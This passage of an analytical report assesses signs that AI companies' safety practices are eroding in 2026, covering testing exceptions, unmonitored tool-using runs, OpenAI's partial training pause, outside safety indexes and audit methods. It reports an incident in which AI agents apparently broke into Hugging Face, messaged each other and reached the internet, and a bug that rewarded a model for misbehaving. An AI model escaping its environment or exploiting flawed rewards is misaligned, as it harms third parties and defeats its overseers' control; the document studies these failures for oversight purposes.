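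The most important exception of 2026 was a standing one. *Deviant Machines* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all ran hacking tests without the safeguards that protect commercial products. Testers have a good reason to turn off the filters that make a model refuse, because they want to know what it can do. That reason doesn't justify skipping monitoring, and OpenAI admits it did not monitor every run in which models used tools. A company could sort its exceptions by asking whether each test would still work with the safeguard on.

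Outsiders don't know which figures AI executives see each month or what their bonuses depend on. OpenAI's disclosed monitoring figures include a target of raising an alarm within 30 minutes of a concerning event surfacing, and the 20% cost. A manager who sees that cost every month but never sees a prevented accident is in the same position as the manager of the $5m check in the invented company.

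Barkett and colleagues argue that competition pushes AI companies to treat safety work as friction, though they offer little direct evidence of how managers talk. The plainest example is xAI, Elon Musk's company. In February 2026 a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there and that Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship. One anonymous person with a possible grudge is weak evidence. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and in June the company replaced a numerical limit on its models' dishonesty with its own judgment, without announcing the change. The three pieces of evidence are much stronger together because they come from different places.

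Changes in wording are the best-documented sign. When companies materially changed an existing commitment in their safety frameworks, they weakened it, removed it or moved it elsewhere about three times in four. Some of these edits have an innocent explanation, since the first frameworks contained guesses that companies should correct as they learn more. That explanation is less convincing when a company removes a number and puts nothing checkable in its place.

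### Did OpenAI really stop training?

In August 2026 several outlets reported that OpenAI had paused or slowed its work on safety grounds, including Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) and Time in Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). This would be a strong sign that the company's safety policy was not eroding, but its own posts describe a narrower pause.

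Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let projects restart one at a time. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's framework defines this as the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

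On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The pause covered only the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The largest planned run was still on hold at that point, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on September 1 and published the system card two days later. On October 23, *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained how OpenAI would resume frontier training with stronger defenses.

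The pause was real, but partial and temporary. OpenAI acted on Astra 25 days before it was sure, and accepted what it called great cost and delays, as a company does when the burden of proof is on the people who want to go ahead. But the broader pause came only after its agents had broken into another company, and the late-May warning had stopped nothing. OpenAI's actions in August are better evidence that it responds to accidents than that it responds to quiet warnings. The company is also the only source for how much work stopped.

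There are other signs that safety can still delay a launch or a training run:

- In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, so that it could run more safety tests, and released it in August. It could not have recalled the model afterwards.
- Anthropic restarted a training run after finding a bug that had rewarded an early version of a model for misbehaving, according to *Deviant Machines*.
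- Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, instead of releasing it openly.

Like the signs of erosion, safety delays can have other explanations. A company short of computing power may welcome a reason to delay, and calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. The best evidence that a policy is holding is a delay that hurt the company and that it could easily have avoided. Anthropic's restarted run probably qualifies, because nobody outside the company would have known about the bug.

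In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also said they supported the option of slowing or pausing development. Both made this conditional on other companies in several countries stopping at the same time, according to the Future of Life Institute, so neither has to change anything internally until then.

### Are AI companies drifting like NASA?

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies show all four mechanisms that preceded Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 737 MAX crashes. They consider AI companies worse placed than NASA or Boeing, which had mature procedures, because the companies are young and their systems are harder to inspect than Challenger's rubber O-rings. On this view, a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. The evidence is stronger for some of the four mechanisms than for others.

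The shortened tests make production pressure easy to believe. The paper's stronger claim is that the burden of proof has moved just as it did at NASA. It cites a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, and two papers on competition and cooperation to support this. These works give reasons to expect companies to cut corners, but they don't document a dispute in which someone at a company had to prove danger.

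**False assurance from past success** fits OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July after a partial fix. It explains less about the period since, because the companies no longer have a clean record. A theory of drift would predict that the new caution fades after an accident, but it may be too early to see that.

Structural secrecy has the best support, though the paper doesn't use that evidence. The paper cites the Hugging Face incident to show that agents can escape, but the late-May warning, which never reached the leaders who needed it, is much closer to the mechanism the paper describes.

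Barkett and colleagues consider **weakened independent oversight** the most advanced mechanism. AI companies write, run and enforce their own rules, and the comparison with Boeing's engineers certifying Boeing's plane is fair. But the FAA had authority for decades before its oversight weakened, while hardly anyone outside AI companies ever had authority over them. Oversight of AI is weak, but in some ways it was stronger in 2026 than in 2023, because California and the EU had begun to enforce rules and a few outside groups had seen internal records.

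Three famous disasters can't show how often drift ends badly. Barkett and colleagues also concede that they have no conclusive evidence, that resignations and policy revisions would look much the same if companies were learning under pressure, and that AI companies are more aware of the danger than NASA was.

One proposed test is whether a company revises its safety policy in response to new information about safety, which would suggest it is learning, or in response to competitors' moves, which would suggest it is normalizing deviance. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI's April 2025 clause about rivals refers directly to competition. Anthropic cited both its competitors and the failings of its tests when it dropped the pause. OpenAI's stricter rules of August 2026 followed a breach and an alarming test result.

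A policy revision soon after a rival's release is almost no evidence that the policy is eroding, because rivals release models so often. Suppose competitors launch 24 important models a year at random times. A revision on any date would then have an 86% chance of falling within 30 days after a launch. To detect erosion, a researcher would have to look at what each edit changed and whether the company cited a safety finding for it.

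### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest attempt to score companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and survey answers from five of the companies.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
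| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four received a lower grade the second time and one received a higher grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The grades are weaker evidence of decline, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that could have lowered some of them. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organized.

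The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so part of the fall may come from harder questions, but Meta's and Mistral's scores fell much further than the average.

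Both indexes depend on what companies let people see. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and ranked OpenAI first of the nine companies for risk assessment. By then an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the reviewers had no way to know this.

### Which signs to believe

Anyone can check changes in the wording of a company's safety policy if the old versions are still available. Outsiders can partly check departures, testing time and whether a safety team exists. Only insiders or auditors with access to the records can check the other five signs, which include who has to prove danger, how long problems stay open and how many waivers managers grant. These five are also the best evidence of what the company does in practice.

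Miles Brundage, who led the readiness team that OpenAI closed in 2024, has since worked with colleagues on how such audits could run. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors read companies' informal analyses and raw test results as well as their formal safety arguments. It also recommends that they judge whether a company looks for hidden faults, because near misses are often early warnings. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a part that a company can install with a predictable effect on risk. An auditor who turns the nine signs into a checklist could make that mistake. Managers who know that an auditor is tracking the average age of open problems can lower it by closing the easy ones, so the auditor should also look at the oldest serious problem.

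Several signs together are stronger evidence of erosion than one, but only if they don't share a cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that safety policy is eroding at 20% of companies, and that a sign appears at 80% of those companies and 40% of the rest. Seeing the sign at a company raises the chance that its policy is eroding from 20% to 33%. Four such signs would raise it to 80% if they were independent. But a company that doubles its staff in a year may rush its tests, reorganize its teams, lose experienced people and build up a backlog, whether or not its standards are slipping. If growth explains all four signs, the chance stays at about 33%.

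A better way to combine signs is to use one to test the innocent explanation for another:

- If automation explains why tests got shorter, the number of serious faults that turn up after release should not rise.
- If a company moved its safety specialists into product teams, they should be able to name a launch they have delayed since.
- If problems stay open longer because reviewers are finding harder ones, the number of new findings should be holding up too.
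- If a departing researcher names a decision, the records from that week should show who objected and what answer they got. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document safety objections and answer them in writing, which would create those records.

The most telling combination of signs is probably a rule that warnings can't stop work until someone proves the danger, and known problems that have been open for a long time. The first can cause the second, because nobody is in a hurry to settle a warning while work can continue without an answer.

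Checking that pair takes access that AI companies have only begun to give. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, talk to its staff and read about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked both groups to look only at July 7 to 13, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Those dates excluded the team's observation in late May and whatever happened to it afterwards.
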